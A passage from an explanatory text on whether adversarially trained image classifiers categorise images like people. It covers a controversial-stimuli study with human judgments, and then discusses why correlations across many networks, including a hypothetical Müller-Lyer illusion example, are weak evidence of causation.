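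### Robust networks and human categories

Illusory contours in a robust network would be less surprising if adversarial training made networks more human-like in general. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used controversial stimuli, which are images that two networks confidently place in different categories. Any person who chooses between the two categories must therefore disagree with at least one network.

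They began with four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. Under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255, these kept 42.2%, 49.7%, 60.1% and 62.3% accuracy. For each pair of classifiers, the researchers made images as follows:

1. They gave each classifier a different target, such as "lion" for one and "golden retriever" for the other.
2. They used BigGAN, a network that generates images resembling ImageNet photographs, and searched over 130 numbers that control its output.
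3. In each round, a search program tried 22 sets of numbers and moved towards those whose images best achieved both targets.
4. After at most 500 rounds they kept the final image. They usually ran the search eight times for each combination of classifiers and targets and selected the three most controversial images.

The search minimised

$$-\log p_1(A)-\log p_2(B),$$

where $p_1(A)$ is the probability that the first classifier gives to its target and $p_2(B)$ is the probability that the second gives to its own. If both are 0.9, the result is about 0.21. If one is 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is about 2.4, so the search can't succeed by convincing only one classifier. It uses no gradients, which means that gradient masking can't mislead it.

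Eight categories and six pairs of classifiers gave 1,008 images. Sixty people each judged 168 of them with no time limit, choosing between the two target categories and rating their confidence, so each image received ten judgments.

| Prediction of a person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers, on images made to target it | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Each of the four, on images made with the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
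| 17 other robust classifiers, on all the images | 60.7% to 73.2% (mean 67.3%) |
| Another participant | 81.3% |
| Majority of the other nine participants | 85.9% |

The four classifiers' agreement with people had to average 50%, because a person's answer always matches exactly one of the two classifiers that an image targets. But each classifier's own agreement was also close to 50%, which the design did not guarantee. In a simulation where one classifier did share people's preferences, Reznik and colleagues found that it reached 85.5% to 87.9% agreement on the images that targeted it. In the real experiment, agreement stayed near 50% even for images that all ten people classified the same way.

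The 17 other classifiers are a fairer test because the researchers used none of them to create or select the images. They agreed with people clearly more often than chance, but 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with each other. They also agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time. Adversarial training has therefore not led these networks to share one set of categories, either with people or with each other.

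The more robust of the 17 models did not agree better with people either. Reznik and colleagues correlated two measures of model-human agreement with parameter count, clean accuracy and accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack. The six rank correlations lay between −0.31 and +0.15, and none was significant. When each of the original four models was tested on images made with the other three, ResNet-101 agreed with people more than Swin-L did, although Swin-L was far more robust.

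With only 17 networks, though, the comparison would detect a modest true correlation of 0.3 only about a fifth of the time. All 17 also had adversarial training, with robust accuracies between 38.8% and 61.4%, so the results provide little evidence about the difference between robust networks and ordinary ones, which score close to zero at the same budget.

Earlier evidence suggests that this larger difference does matter. Reznik and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte used networks trained on digits or small photographs. They generated images that an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one classified differently, and people tended to agree with the adversarially trained network. Gaziv and colleagues likewise found that perturbations from robust networks changed human answers far more than those from a standard network. Adversarial training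 may bring a network part of the way towards human vision, and further gains in robust accuracy may add little.

Reznik and colleagues reconcile the findings by explaining that adversarial training makes a network's answer stable within a small distance of each training photograph. It does not directly constrain the network's answers for images further away, and the controversial images can be well outside that distance. This is another form of the difference between sensitivity and bias, because a network can be stable around every photograph and still categorize other images quite differently from people.

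Illusion figures such as the Müller-Lyer drawing also differ from photographs by much more than 4/255, so adversarial training on ImageNet does not directly determine how a network responds to them. The training could affect the illusion only through features that the network uses for both kinds of image.

### What a correlation across models can show

Reznik and colleagues draw no causal conclusions from differences between their 17 models, because the models varied in training method, training data and architecture. The same problem affects Hoak and colleagues' study and would affect a study of geometric illusions across existing networks.

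In a hypothetical study, a researcher measures the Müller-Lyer illusion and robust accuracy in six networks, three with ordinary training and three with adversarial training.

| Network | Training | Illusion strength | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary | 2% | 12% |
| 2 | ordinary | 4% | 10% |
| 3 | ordinary | 6% | 8% |
| 4 | adversarial | 8% | 52% |
| 5 | adversarial | 10% | 50% |
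| 6 | adversarial | 12% | 48% |

Across all six networks, the correlation between illusion strength and robust accuracy is 0.84. But among networks with the same training, those with stronger illusions are *less* robust. The overall correlation is positive because adversarial training raised both illusion strength and robust accuracy. Strengthening the illusion in network 1 could therefore make it easier to attack.

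Treating related networks as independent can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Hoak and colleagues' 118 models include nine versions of one network, ReAlnet, and many versions of ResNet and ConvNeXt. With 118 independent networks, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to be significant at the 5% level. If the models behaved like 20 independent families, the correlation would have to be about 0.44. The neural average's correlation of 0.36 is therefore significant with 118 independent cases but not with 20. The true number is unknown and probably lies between the two.

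A weak correlation is also ambiguous. Human likeness may have little to do with robustness, or an unreliable measure may have obscured a real connection, as misclassifying networks would in an illusion study. Human likeness could also help some architectures and harm others, so that the effects cancel. Still, the weak average correlations show that a high overall human-likeness score is a poor reason to expect a network to resist attacks.

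Comparing closely matched networks would be more informative. Hoak and colleagues' list includes versions of ResNet-50 with ordinary training, with adversarial training at different budgets, and with training on images with altered textures. A researcher could attach the same length readout to each version, measure its Müller-Lyer illusion and run AutoAttack. Because these versions share an architecture, a steady change in the illusion as the adversarial training budget rises would suggest that adversarial training affects how the network judges length, but not that the illusion affects robustness.
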